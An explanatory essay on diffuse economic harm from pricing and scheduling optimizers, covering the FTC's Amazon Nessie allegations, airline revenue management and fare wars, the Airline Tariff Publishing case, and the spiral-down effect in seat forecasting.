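# Diffuse economic harm from optimizing software, and why investigations seldom name it

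## What a diffuse harm is and how an optimizer could cause one

Companies use software to make many routine commercial decisions, such as what to charge for a hotel room, how many cheap seats to offer on a flight, which crew will fly it, and which shares to buy and sell. Programs like these are optimizers, which means they repeatedly choose prices, quantities, rosters or orders to maximize a stated measure such as revenue. Their choices can cost a great many people a little money each, and often nobody investigates because no single event gives anyone a reason to.

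A pricing program that Amazon ran from 2015 to 2019, known internally as Project Nessie, gives an idea of the sums involved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, is suing Amazon partly over this program. According to the FTC's *Complaint* (2023), Nessie predicted whether the store with the lowest price for a product would follow if Amazon charged more. Where that looked likely, Amazon raised its price and kept it there once the other store had followed. In April 2018 customers bought more than 8 million items at prices set with Nessie, for almost $194 million in all, or about $24 an item. Amazon estimated its extra profit for all of 2018 at $334 million. If April was a typical month, that comes to three or four dollars an item. Shoppers would have had trouble noticing, since another store would often have had the same raised price. By Amazon's calculations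 the extra profit from 2016 through 2018 passed $1 billion, not counting what people overpaid at the stores that followed.

Amazon disputes this account. A spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the FTC had "grossly" mischaracterized an old program. The company says it used Nessie on a subset of products to stop its price matching from pushing some prices unsustainably low, and that the program did not work as intended and was scrapped. The case has not reached trial, and in October 2026 the two sides were still arguing over a start date in late March 2027, according to Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*.

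A diffuse harm is a loss spread so thinly over many people or firms that each victim's share is hard to notice or trace. If the FTC is right, Nessie caused one. The shares can be far smaller than a few dollars. The markets magazine The Trade reported that researchers at the UK's Financial Conduct Authority put the cost of races between very fast trading programs at 0.42 basis points of trading volume. That is 42 pence on a £10,000 trade, and about $4.8 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

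Diffuse harms may never get a post-mortem, which here means any inquiry into what went wrong, by a regulator, a court, a company or researchers. A plane crash or a bank failure has a date, a list of victims and somebody whose job is to explain it. A shopper who has overpaid by four dollars has no such event to point to and would spend more than that on complaining. Nessie was investigated, but as one count in a much larger monopoly case against Amazon.

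To put a figure on a loss, a post-mortem needs a counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the software had been absent or different. Such comparisons are common in law. *How should economic damage be assessed?* (Cours d'appel, 2024), guidance from the French courts of appeal, gives the general principle of comparing the observed situation with the one the claimant would have been in without the harmful event. This comparison is hard to make for an optimizer because, without the program, a person with a spreadsheet would still have to set a price and might set the same one. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) points out that every seller in history has had to decide what to ask and which offers to accept, and that only the method of deciding is new.

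According to the FTC, Amazon turned Nessie on and off at least eight times. Prices while the program was off are some guide to what prices would have been without it, but the regular pauses fell in the holiday season and around Prime Day, Amazon's own sale, when prices change for many other reasons.

### Revenue management in outline

Airlines operate some of the longest-running optimizers, which they use for revenue management (also called yield management). The software forecasts demand and limits cheap sales to keep capacity for customers who will pay more.

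The practice developed after the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 freed US carriers to set their own fares. New airlines with lower costs undercut the established ones, and American Airlines, one of the largest, could not afford to cut every fare. But most of a flight's cost is fixed, as van Ryzin and Talluri explain, so a seat that would otherwise fly empty costs almost nothing to fill. American wanted to sell those spare seats cheaply without letting its business travelers buy them, so it attached conditions to the cheap tickets. Passengers had to buy 30 days ahead, stay at least seven days and give up any refund. American also capped the number of cheap seats on each flight and saved the rest for what Horner (2010), in *Mothers of Invention*, calls "late-arriving, high-yielding demand", which mostly means business travelers.

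The outcome is a set of fare classes, which are different prices, each with its own conditions, for the same kind of seat on the same plane. Take an imaginary flight with 100 seats, a $150 fare with conditions and a $400 fare without them. If the airline expects about 30 late bookings at $400, its system might hold back 30 seats, called the protection level, and sell the other 70 at $150. Seats fly empty if the protection level is too high, but if it is too low, the airline sells too many seats at $150 and has to turn away people who would have paid $400. The system must use a forecast to compare a certain $150 sale now with a possible $400 sale later, so an error in the forecast causes an error in the protection level.

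No reasonably sized team of analysts could do this by hand. Van Ryzin and Talluri describe a large airline with thousands of flights a day and hundreds of thousands of origin-destination pairs, each on sale at dozens of prices, for hundreds of days ahead. In most systems the software handles the routine decisions and alerts human analysts when something looks unusual, so even here the software alone is seldom responsible for the outcome. Other businesses use versions of the same method. Some, including low-cost airlines, mainly change the price instead of limiting the number of cheap seats.

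Van Ryzin and Talluri report that, by most estimates, revenue management brings in 4% to 5% of an airline's revenue, roughly what many airlines earn as profit in a good year. Part of that gain comes from customers who pay more than they otherwise would have. Another part comes from filling seats that would have flown empty with people who would have driven or stayed at home. Those people are better off, so the figure is not a measure of harm.

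### Four routes from optimizer to harm

An optimizer can go wrong by learning from data that its own decisions produced. Suppose the forecast of full-fare demand for the imaginary flight is too low, so the system holds back only 20 seats. Some travelers who would have paid $400, and who can accept the conditions of the cheaper fare, buy $150 tickets that are still on sale. The airline's records now contain more cheap sales and fewer expensive ones. The next forecast is even lower, the protection level drops again, and more travelers find cheap tickets. This loop is called spiral-down. The airline can't see the original mistake in its sales records, because each round of cheap sales makes the low forecast look correct.

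Programs can also do harm by reacting to one another. According to the FTC, Nessie was profitable because other stores' programs copied Amazon's price increases as well as its cuts. Such reactions can lead to a supracompetitive price, one above the level that competition between the same sellers would produce. Algorithmic collusion is when pricing programs sustain such prices, with or without an agreement between their owners. Prices can also rise without collusion. If one seller's program responds to every price cut within minutes, a slower rival gains little by cutting and may keep its price up. The faster seller then only has to stay slightly below that price. In financial markets, programs can instead push prices down, each selling because the others are.

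Rivals can end up moving their prices together without watching each other if they take advice from the same company. A vendor that recommends rents to many landlords in a city, or room rates to competing hotels, may use data from all its clients and can nudge their prices in the same direction. Each landlord deals only with the vendor. Courts have to decide whether that amounts to an agreement among the landlords, but tenants pay any resulting increase in rent either way.

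An optimizer can also remove slack, the spare capacity that engineers and schedulers keep for emergencies. Reserve crews and long gaps between flights cost an airline money every day and earn it back only on bad days. A scheduling program that minimizes cost will trim them unless its designers have put a realistic price on a bad day. The tighter roster works well for months. Then a storm grounds part of the fleet, crews end up in the wrong cities with nobody to replace them, and the delays spread well beyond the storm. People blame the weather, which is partly right, but a looser roster might have absorbed the disruption. The damage is easy to see because a collapse like this makes headlines, but it is hard to trace to the thousands of small savings made in the months before.

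### Broken software and software that works

Much diffuse harm involves no software fault. A program that finds a profitable way to raise prices is working as intended, so an engineer who checked it would find nothing to repair. In an everyday software failure, by contrast, the program does something its owner did not want, such as crashing or sending an order twice. Engineers can look for the fault, and their repair is good evidence of the cause.

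Spiral-down fits neither description well. The code runs exactly as written, but its owner loses money because the programmers made a wrong assumption about how customers behave. An airline in that position may have no error message to investigate, only disappointing revenue, which a weak economy or a new competitor could plausibly explain.

Telling the two apart also requires knowing what the owner wanted, and the FTC and Amazon disagree about what Nessie was for. The FTC alleges that the program existed only to raise prices and that it succeeded. Amazon says it existed to prevent absurdly low prices and did not work as intended. Shoppers paid the same prices whichever account is correct.

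### Whose loss it is

Something that hurts a company can help its customers. In a fare war, airlines cut prices so far that some lose money, and passengers fly cheaply while it lasts. PeopleExpress, a low-cost airline of the early 1980s, failed after American used its new revenue management system to match or beat PeopleExpress's fares in every market the smaller airline served. While both airlines were competing, travelers could get low fares on two airlines instead of one. They might have lost later if fares rose once PeopleExpress was gone, but that would be a separate harm and would need its own evidence.

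Sometimes the alleged victims are firms and the gain goes to another firm. In August 2026 the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon over how it priced advertisements on its site, alleging that it had overcharged advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Advertisers may have passed some of any overcharge on to shoppers, who would be even less likely to know they had been harmed. Workers can also be harmed when firms and customers benefit. For example, a roster may save an airline money and keep fares down by giving crews worse hours.

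An overcharge mostly moves money from the buyer to the seller, so the economy as a whole may lose much less than the buyers do. It still loses something when people stop buying. The FTC alleges that Amazon's unit sales fell under Nessie even as its profits rose.

### Could it, did it, and how much

Medicine has long dealt with harms that have many possible causes, and courts have adopted some of its vocabulary. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for US judges, distinguishes whether a substance can cause a disease from whether it did so in a particular person. The same distinction works for software, where general causation is proof that a kind of software can cause a kind of harm, and specific causation is proof that the software caused the harm in a particular case.

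Evidence that software can cause a harm often doesn't show that it caused a particular one. An experiment in which pricing programs compete in a simulated market may show that they can drive prices up without explaining why fuel costs more in a given town, though it does make a suspicious pattern there easier to believe. Toxicology and epidemiology support each other in a similar way. According to the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025), laboratory knowledge of how a substance acts helps in judging whether a pattern in a population is causal, and population data help in judging whether laboratory results carry over to people.

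The attributable share of a measured harm is the part that would have been absent without the software. Green and colleagues give a medical example. Of 100 people exposed to a substance, 40 fall ill within a year, compared with 20 of 200 people not exposed, or 10 in every 100. So 30 of the 40 illnesses in the exposed group, or 75%, are attributable to the exposure. Similarly, if monthly rents rose by $40 in buildings that adopted a pricing program and by $10 in similar buildings that did not, the candidate share is $30 of the $40, also 75%.

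It is only a candidate because, as Green and colleagues stress, "attributable" in this calculation does not yet mean "caused by". Landlords who buy pricing software may have been about to raise rents anyway. Doctors use the term "signature diseases" for those that occur only after exposure to one agent. High rents and airline failures have no such signature. Horner lists fuel prices, recession, the aftermath of the September 11 attacks and mismanagement among the causes that ruined airlines that already had revenue management systems.

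The comparison group is also less reliable for rents than for illnesses, because a landlord without the program may raise rents after seeing the neighbors do it, just as other stores allegedly followed Amazon. In that case, the program also caused part of the $10 rise in the buildings without it, and 75% is too low. But if the managers whom the program replaced would have charged the same rents, 75% is too high, and the program's true share is zero even though it set all of those rents.

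## Airline fare wars, 1979 to 1995

US airlines lost nearly $13 billion between 1990 and 1993, when revenue management systems were already in wide use. Fares repeatedly dropped in sudden bursts during those years. In *Causes and Consequences of Airline Fare Wars*, the economists Morrison and Winston (1996) tried to measure how often these fare wars happened, what set them off and how much profit they cost. Their data cover 1979 to 1995, so they exclude the airline losses after 2000.

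### Counting the wars

Airlines don't declare fare wars, so Morrison and Winston identified them by changes in a route's average fare. By their definition, a war begins when the average fare falls by at least 20% from one quarter to the next, and ends as soon as it rises by any amount. Falling costs could not explain drops that large, because the industry's average costs never fell by more than 6.3% in a quarter. Seasonal discounts could explain them, and so could the arrival of a low-cost airline, which may lower a route's fares permanently. The economists allowed for both in their analysis.

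The fares came from a government survey that samples 10% of all airline tickets each quarter. Morrison and Winston started with the 1,000 busiest domestic routes and kept the 521 that had enough passengers and complete records. On average, a war cut fares by 32.4%, and nearly 90% of wars were over within two quarters. Fares took much longer to recover. Between Los Angeles and San Francisco, for example, a war that began in 1990 cut the average one-way fare from $93 to $50, and it took seven quarters after the war ended for the fare to return to its earlier level.

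To check their count, they compared it with the number of articles about fare wars in two national newspapers and a trade magazine. The correlation was 75%, so the rule roughly matches what people at the time considered fare wars. Typically no more than 13% of the routes had fare wars at the same time, except in 1992, when the figure reached nearly 35%.

### American's four fares

Morrison and Winston trace the 1992 peak to American Airlines' plan to simplify its prices. By then 94% of travelers were flying on discount tickets with awkward conditions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New Air Fares Aimed at Cutting Confusion*, and American's chairman, Robert Crandall, called the pricing system "broke". In April 1992 American introduced "value pricing", which had four types of fare: one first-class fare, one coach fare without conditions and two discount fares for people who booked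 ahead.

The plan cut the number of fares in American's reservation system from 500,000 to 70,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Airlines Unveils Radical Plan to Cut Fares* (1992). The price of an unrestricted round trip between Los Angeles and New York dropped from $1,504 to $920, while the cheapest advance ticket fell only from $549 to $460. Crandall expected the change to cost American about $100 million in the second quarter, but the airline hoped to gain $300 million to $350 million a year in the long run, mainly from business travelers who had cut back on flying. Most of its large rivals immediately adopted most of the new structure.

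The peace ended in less than two months, when Northwest Airlines announced that an adult traveling with a child could fly free. A day later, American halved its discount fares for the summer. A coast-to-coast round trip now cost $200, according to the Los Angeles Times' *American Air's Half-Price Sale Spurs Fare War*, and most other major airlines matched it. An analyst quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Falling Fares To Test Airlines' Staying Power* called this "oneupmanship" by an airline that wanted "to stay in control". American gave up value pricing in October.

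Northwest and Continental sued American for predatory pricing, which means selling cheaply to drive rivals out of business. The Los Angeles Times' *Suit Accuses American of Illegal Pricing* describes an argument about motives, in which Continental cited American's public statements as proof of its intent. Crandall had blamed low fares on airlines that kept flying while bankrupt, and had asked the government to take away their licenses.

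Executives seem to have started this war. Revenue management depends on having many fares to ration, and the worst year for fare wars began when the country's largest airline abolished most of its fares. Software could still have affected how fast the cuts spread, since airlines followed one another's fares by computer.

### Dividing up the loss

To find out what made wars more likely in general, Morrison and Winston used a probit model, a standard statistical method for outcomes that either happen or don't. For each route in each quarter, the model gives the probability of a war as

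P(war) = Φ(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Each x is a fact about the route, the airlines on it or the economy, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. The sum in the brackets is a score, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns that score into a probability between 0 and 1. The data cover 487 routes over 67 quarters, or 32,629 observations.

Fare wars were more likely on routes with more competitors and on routes whose airlines also competed with each other on many other routes, which economists call multimarket contact. The economy also had an influence. Airlines order planes years ahead, so they have too many seats to fill when growth falls short of what they expected. To capture this, Morrison and Winston projected the previous eleven years' growth in gross domestic product (GDP) two years forward and measured how far the projection missed. Their model also included the seasons,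 costs, bankruptcies, airlines new to the route and whether the route already had a fare war.

None of Morrison and Winston's variables measures software. According to one theory, price wars start because firms can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its prices. Morrison and Winston left out a variable for this theory, partly because yield management systems gave airlines a good idea of how their rivals were allocating seats.

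They then estimated the lost profit by calculating what airlines would have earned if each route had kept its fare from the quarter before the war. Undoing a 32.4% cut takes a 47.9% rise, which they multiplied by the probability of a war and by the industry's domestic passenger revenue. Only part of the result is profit, because fewer people fly when fares are higher. They assumed that a 1% fare rise loses 0.7% of passengers, so revenue grows by about 0.3%, and that carrying fewer people saves costs equal to about 0.14% of revenue. Each dollar of the fare difference therefore represents 44 cents of lost profit.

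Fare wars cost the airline industry an estimated $7.8 billion from 1979 to 1995, though the total depends heavily on the assumptions. Losses ran at around $300 million a year in the 1980s and peaked at $1.53 billion in 1992. In 1994 they were an estimated $1.04 billion, far more than the industry's net loss of $280 million that year.

| Assumption | Lost profit, 1979–95 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | $7.8 billion |
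| A war starts with a 25% fall in fares | $5.2 billion |
| A war starts with a 15% fall in fares | $11.3 billion |
| A war ends only when fares rise 25% | nearly $20 billion |
| A 1% fare rise loses 1% of passengers | $3.6 billion |
| A 1% fare rise loses 0.5% of passengers | $10.7 billion |

The $20 billion figure deserves the least weight. Under the rule used to calculate it, fare wars last almost twice as long, and their number matches the newspaper coverage much less well.

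Morrison and Winston estimate that competition on the route accounts for 28% of the loss, unpredictable GDP for 25% and multimarket contact for 13%. Summer discounting and the arrival of new airlines account for less than 5% each. The method divides the loss according to how much each variable adds to the score, so it can only assign the loss to variables that were measured. If software made fare wars more likely, its effect is counted under whichever of those variables moved with it.

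Even the measured causes are open to interpretation. Elizabeth Bailey, whose comment appeared with the paper, pointed out that the GDP effect partly reflects how airlines behave. They all ordered planes at the same time because none wanted to lose market share, and then they all had too many. Attributing a quarter of the loss to "the economy" in a report would leave out those decisions.

Passengers gained what the airlines lost. Morrison and Winston treat $7.8 billion as the minimum that travelers saved, about a tenth of their total benefit from fare deregulation. People who would have flown anyway saved the full amount of each cut, while the airlines recovered some of that money from the extra passengers the low fares attracted. If the airlines' losses count as harm, it fell on shareholders and on staff who lost their jobs when airlines shrank.

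Dennis Carlton, the other commentator, doubted whether anyone could have avoided the loss. The calculation removes fare wars and keeps everything else the same. Carlton argued that if a law had banned them, more airlines might have entered the market, or fares might have settled at a lower level all year round, and the $7.8 billion might have disappeared anyway. The authors replied that they were imagining airlines that were more disciplined in ordering planes and setting prices, not a legal ban.

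Carlton's objection also applies to software. To judge how far software is to blame, the airlines' losses should be compared with those of an industry that had the same empty seats in the same recession but fought its fare wars without software. Nobody knows how much less that industry would have lost.

### The time trend

Software could, however, help explain one result in the model. Other things being equal, fare wars became more likely over time. The score rises by 0.010 a quarter, or about 0.66 over the whole period. A route with a 2% chance of a fare war in 1979 would have about an 8% chance by the end of 1995. Morrison and Winston suggest that competition may have kept getting fiercer after deregulation, or that information technology may have made it easier for airlines to watch and respond to rivals' fares.

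The model's trend variable is a count of quarters, from 1 at the end of 1978 to 69 at the end of 1995, and has the same value on every route. Competition, computing power and anything else that grew steadily over those years would all produce the same upward slope, so the model can't separate their effects. To do that, a researcher would need something that differed between airlines at the same moment, such as the date when each one installed its system. The researcher could then compare routes flown by early adopters with routes flown by late ones in the same quarter.

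The paper contains two weak clues about whether the software started the fare wars. Morrison and Winston tried one trend for 1979 to 1983 and another for 1984 onward, and the fit was no better than with a single straight line. So there was no obvious jump around the time that American began using its new system against PeopleExpress. They also estimated how each airline's presence affected the chance of a war. American was a pioneer of revenue management, yet its presence made almost no difference to the chance of a war in average fares, and it made wars in the fares typical of business travelers less likely. This counts only slightly against the idea that the software started the wars, because American's rivals acquired systems of their own and the airline was unusual in many other ways.

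Writing about the same years, Carlton noted that computer networks had greatly improved the flow of information between airlines, and found it interesting that this "seems not to have affected the frequency of price wars". He did not test this observation. It may be compatible with the trend, though the two appear to conflict, because Carlton seems to have been thinking of how often wars actually happened, while the trend is what remains after the model has allowed for competition, the economy and everything else in it.

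### When one airline has the software and when both do

In a simulation, researchers can change the software and keep everything else the same, which they can't do with the historical record. Belobaba and Wilson, of MIT's Flight Transportation Laboratory, simulated two identical airlines, Alpha and Beta, on a single nonstop route. Each flew one 100-seat plane at the same time of day and sold the same four types of fare. Demand was 90% of the seats on offer. An airline without yield management accepted bookings in the order they arrived until the plane was full.

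When only Alpha had a yield management system, its revenue rose by 8.2% and Beta's fell by 1.4%, for a combined gain of 3.4%. Beta's revenue fell because Alpha turned away some cheap bookings to save seats for later, and those travelers booked with Beta. Beta's plane then filled up early and had no room for the late travelers who would have paid the most, while Alpha still had seats for them.

When both airlines had the system, each gained about equally, and their combined revenue rose by 8.3%. Neither could now fill the other's plane with low-fare passengers, but neither needed to, because travelers who couldn't get a cheap seat on one plane had trouble finding one on the other. Belobaba and Wilson attribute the gain to making people pay fares closer to the most they were willing to pay.

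The damage to a rival could be larger when the airlines were less evenly matched. In one version, the stronger airline had two flights a day and the weaker one had a single flight, scheduled at the same time as one of the stronger airline's. When only the stronger airline had the software, its revenue rose by 26.8% and the weaker airline's fell by 4.8%. When both had it, revenue rose by 26.9% for the stronger airline and 2.2% for the weaker one.

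Given these results, the software probably did not cause the airlines' losses of the early 1990s, at least not in this way. Yield management hurt airlines that lacked it, and PeopleExpress may have been one of them. Once it had spread through the industry, it should have raised airlines' revenue at passengers' expense. If so, the harm fell on passengers, and an inquiry into the industry's losses would not have looked for it there.

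However, the simulated airlines could only ration seats at fixed fares, so no fare war could break out. A newer model by Aniko Öry and Kevin Williams of Yale and a colleague at the University of Chicago lets two airlines change their prices in response to each other. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Flying into uncharted territory* reports that the two can undercut each other until both have sold too many seats too early. The airlines then lose their best-paying customers, and people who need a flight the next day can't get one. An airline earned more when it ignored its rival's prices but still monitored the rival in other ways.

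There is some evidence for general causation, since in a model, pricing that reacts to a competitor can lose its owners money. In other simulations, though, pricing programs have pushed prices up. Evidence that reactive pricing caused losses on real routes between 1979 and 1995 is missing.

### The Airline Tariff Publishing case

The Department of Justice was investigating airlines for keeping fares too high even as they complained that fares were too low. In December 1992, after a three-year investigation, it sued eight large airlines and the Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), a data company that they partly owned. The department's announcement, *JUSTICE DEPARTMENT FILES PRICE FIXING SUIT AGAINST EIGHT AIRLINES* (1992), accused the airlines of using ATP's computers for "an elaborate dialogue with one another about future fares". An FTC official later called the suit "the first horizontal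 price-fixing case in cyberspace", where "horizontal" means between competitors.

The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP) collected fares from almost every US airline and sent them to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994) explains how airlines could use this system to negotiate fares with each other. An airline could give a fare a first ticket date, when it would go on sale, and a last ticket date, when it would end. It could also add footnote codes. Travel agents saw one route at a time and could not see the codes. The airlines ran the whole feed through their own programs every day, which sorted the changes and showed which ones belonged together.

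An airline that wanted higher fares filed them with a first ticket date some weeks away. Nobody could buy tickets at those fares yet, so the airline lost no customers by proposing them. Rivals that agreed filed the same increase with the same date. Those that disagreed filed something else, and the first airline kept postponing the date until everyone had agreed. A Continental employee wrote that new fares "can be delayed again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

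The government's best example concerns flights between Dallas and Chicago in April 1989. American had offered a discount on a few flights a day, and Delta offered the same discount on all of its flights. American matched Delta but set a last ticket date only a few days away. It also filed the same low fares, with the same footnote code and end date, between Dallas and Atlanta, two of Delta's hubs. A Delta employee recognized this as "obvious retaliation". Delta went back to discounting two flights, and American withdrew its Dallas-Atlanta fares. According to the Department of Justice, many travelers paid up to $138 more for a round trip as a result.

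This was an example of multimarket contact, with a threat on one route settling a dispute on another. The shared fare system made such threats easier to read. Morrison and Winston's 13% share for multimarket contact may therefore include some of that system's influence.

The government said it had found more than fifty agreements affecting hundreds of pairs of cities between 1988 and 1990. Its economist looked at 29 of the 400 markets affected by one agreement and estimated that passengers there had overpaid by at least $11 million.

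All the defendants settled, two immediately and the others in March 1994. They admitted nothing, and no court ruled on the evidence. For ten years, the settlements barred the airlines from using first ticket dates and allowed last ticket dates only in narrow circumstances, such as an advertised sale.

In this case, investigators named a computer system and sued the company that ran it. But ATP's system was a communication channel, not an optimizer. It had no information about how many seats each airline was selling at each fare, which is what revenue management decides. The airlines' own staff chose what to propose and whom to punish.

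Removing the signals did not lower fares for long. Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts it was less likely to affect. Prices fell during the investigation and rose again after the settlement, and Miller concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion. Perhaps the airlines were careful while the government was watching, and then found other ways to coordinate. Morrison and Winston found that, by the end of 1995, the settlement had made no measurable difference to the likelihood of fare wars.

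Fast information about fares could either cause fare wars or prevent them, so people could suspect airline computers of both. Airlines have less reason to cut fares when they expect rivals to match quickly, which keeps fares high. But when an airline cuts anyway, because it is bankrupt or has too many planes, fast matching spreads the low fare everywhere at once. An investigator therefore can't infer from airlines' better computers which way fares should have moved. A rise in fare wars is also poor evidence that the computers were to blame, since a fall would have fitted the theory just as well.

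### Fares set with AI

Today's complaints are about fares that are too high. The main worry is that airlines will use AI and personal data to work out the most each traveler will pay. In December 2025 a group of senators wrote to the FTC about Fetcherr, an AI company that develops pricing algorithms for airlines. Their letter quotes the company on using "past purchase behaviors" and "customer lifetime value" (Office of Senator Warner, 2025). According to *Airline Lobby Backs Ban on Surveillance Pricing* (Maharishi, 2026), the head of the airlines' trade group told Congress in June 2026 that the group would support a ban on the practice, but insisted that no airline does it.

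In October 2026 the FTC ordered Delta, United, JetBlue and six companies in other industries to explain how they set prices. The orders are part of a study and imply no wrongdoing (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). On December 1 eight people filed a proposed class action accusing Delta of breaking its promises about AI and personal data, according to TechSpot's *Delta Air Lines sued over claims it uses AI and personal data* (2026). Delta says it has "zero tolerance for discriminatory or predatory pricing".

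A second worry, closer to the ATP case, is that pricing programs at different airlines might draw on rivals' confidential data, through a shared supplier or through data sets that several airlines buy. Modi argues in a law review article, *Reaching Colluding Altitude*, that this could coordinate fares without any agreement that a court would recognize. Modi doesn't show that it has happened, and outsiders can't easily check because airlines keep their programs' inputs secret.

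The FTC may be able to do little with what it learns about airlines. According to a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), the agency proposed in August 2026 to treat the undisclosed use of personal data in prices as a possible unfair or deceptive practice. That policy rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which, as Modi explains, exempts airlines. The Department of Transportation has similar powers over airlines, and Modi wants it to use those powers on pricing algorithms.

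## Airline booking systems that learned to sell too cheaply

An airline's revenue management system can lose the airline money even if rivals do nothing. In a process called spiral-down, selling cheap tickets lowers the system's forecast of high-fare demand, which leads it to sell more cheap tickets. This requires only a wrong assumption about customers and a program that keeps updating its forecast. Researchers have described the loop mathematically and reproduced it in simulations. Conditions in the US suited spiral-down after 2000. Airlines lost far more money in that period than in the previous two decades, but they also had several other serious problems.

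### Littlewood's rule

Many systems set protection levels with a rule that Ken Littlewood of the British airline BOAC devised in 1972. On the imaginary flight with fares of $150 and $400, holding a seat back is the better bet as long as the chance of selling it at $400 is above 150/400, or 37.5%. That chance is nearly 100% for the first seat and shrinks with each further one. Littlewood's rule is to stop when it reaches 37.5%. In general:

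protection level = the (1 − low fare ÷ high fare) quantile of forecast high-fare demand

In this example, that is the number of seats that high-fare demand has a 62.5% chance of not exceeding (the 0.625 quantile). If the airline expects 30 late bookings on average, the number is slightly more than 30. Airlines with many fares use an extension of this method called expected marginal seat revenue.

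The rule gives the best answer when the two fares attract separate groups of people and the cheap group books first. Demand for $400 tickets then doesn't depend on how many $150 tickets are on sale. If some travelers would pay $400 but prefer to pay $150, putting more $150 tickets on sale reduces demand for the $400 ones.

### One flight, repeated many times

Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, worked through an example of an airline that overlooks these flexible travelers. A plane has 100 seats, a full fare of 1 and a cheap fare of 0.7. The airline believes that an average of 75 people want cheap tickets and that another 75 will then come along and pay the full fare. In fact, three groups of about 50 arrive in this order:

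- people who will only buy a cheap ticket
- flexible people, who will pay the full fare but take a cheap ticket if they can get one
- people who will only buy a full-fare ticket.

Littlewood's rule calls for the 0.3 quantile of the airline's forecast, which is 70 seats. The best protection level is 95, because about 100 people will pay the full fare if the cheap tickets run out early enough. If exactly 50 people from each group turn up, the results are:

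| Protection level | Cheap tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (best) | 5 | 95 | 98.5 |
| 70 (the mistaken forecast) | 30 | 70 | 91 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 | 82 |
| 0 (worst) | 100 | 0 | 70 |

When the number of travelers varies randomly, revenue averages about 96.5 at the best level, 91 at a level of 70, and 71 at zero. So the mistaken forecast alone costs the airline about 6% of the best possible revenue. The airline loses more when it tries to improve the forecast by learning from its sales.

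At a protection level of 70, the airline sells 30 cheap tickets and has 70 seats left. About 100 people would pay the full fare, but the airline can record at most 70 full-fare sales, fewer than the 75 it expected. If it took 70 as its new forecast, Littlewood's rule would give a protection level of about 65. The next flight would then have 35 cheap tickets and at most 65 full-fare sales, and the level would drop to about 61. Once there are more than 50 cheap tickets, flexible travelers start buying them too. Full-fare sales can exceed the protection level only when some cheap tickets go unsold, which rarely happens in this example until the level is already very low. Until then, each flight's records can only confirm or lower the forecast.

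Real systems average over many flights, so they move more slowly. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated the flight ten times, starting from a protection level of 100, and charted the level over 2,000 departures, more than five years of daily service. It moved toward its worst possible value, at which the airline earns about a quarter less than the best possible revenue. At that value, the flexible travelers all fly at the cheap fare, while most of those who would only have bought a full-fare ticket find the plane full.

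Airlines know that sales understate demand when a fare sells out, and their systems usually add an estimate of the customers turned away. In this example, a perfect estimate would solve the problem, because the airline would count about 100 people willing to pay the full fare and Littlewood's rule would reserve 95 seats for them. But if the flexible travelers book first, 30 of them get the cheap tickets, leaving 20 flexible travelers and 50 full-fare ones. The airline has no record of what those 30 would have paid, so even with a perfect estimate it counts only 70 people and reserves fewer seats.

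Kleywegt and colleagues warn that spiral-down can occur with or without the correction. The full version of the paper, by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), gives mathematical conditions under which it occurs. These results are good evidence of general causation.

### Why the old assumption failed after 2000

Cheap tickets still carried strict conditions in October 2001. American's cheapest fare on one route, $458, required booking 21 days ahead, staying over a Saturday night and traveling on certain days of the week, according to Dar's 2006 MIT thesis, *Modelling the Performance of Revenue Management Systems in Different Competitive Environments*. An economy ticket without conditions cost $2,262. Few business travelers would accept the conditions, so the assumption of separate groups was roughly right.

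Low-cost airlines sold simpler tickets, and their share of the market grew from 5% in 1990 to 25% in 2003. The older airlines matched their fares, and some also dropped their ticket conditions. In January 2005 Delta, then the third-largest US airline, introduced "SimpliFares", which capped economy fares at $499 and abolished the Saturday-night-stay rule. The plan resembled the simplified fares that American had tried and abandoned in 1992. The other large airlines matched Delta. On one route that April, a traveler who booked a week ahead paid $184, while the full fare was $404. Many people who would have paid $404 could now buy a cheaper ticket.

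Some later falls in protection levels were correct. When fares move closer together, Littlewood's rule holds back fewer seats even if the forecast is perfect, because each lower-fare sale gives up less revenue. In Dar's example, cutting the top fare from $1,000 to $600 and the next one from $700 to $525 reduces the protection level for the top fare from 13 seats to 6, with no change in demand. An investigator who found falling protection levels in an airline's records would need to separate this effect from spiral-down.

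### Repairs and what they were worth

The best-known repair is hybrid forecasting, which forecasts demand separately for two kinds of customer. Some buy a particular ticket even though a cheaper one is available, and the system forecasts their demand in the traditional way. Others buy the cheapest ticket on offer. For them, the system forecasts total demand and then estimates how many would pay each higher fare if the cheaper ones were unavailable. For example, if 130 of these customers want to fly and 8.5% of them would pay the top fare, the forecast for the top fare is 11 people, even if they have all bought cheap tickets in the past.

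Estimating that 8.5% is the difficult part. In *Willingness-to-Pay in Airline Revenue Management*, Boyer (2010) studied ways to do it using only an airline's past bookings. Boyer also describes a second repair, fare adjustment, which makes the system account for passengers' willingness to pay when it chooses which fares to sell.

Dar tested hybrid forecasting in the Passenger Origin-Destination Simulator, a program that originated at Boeing and simulates travelers choosing between competing airlines. One version had two similar airlines that both used simplified fares on every route. Another had four airlines, including a low-cost carrier, and kept the old fare conditions on routes where that carrier didn't compete.

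| Comparison in Dar's simulations | Change in revenue |
|---|---|
| Simplified fares instead of the old ones | −16.0% |
| Traditional revenue management instead of none, with the old fares | +7.2% |
| Traditional revenue management instead of none, with simplified fares | +18.8% |
| Hybrid instead of traditional forecasting, two airlines | +2.6% for the airline that switched |
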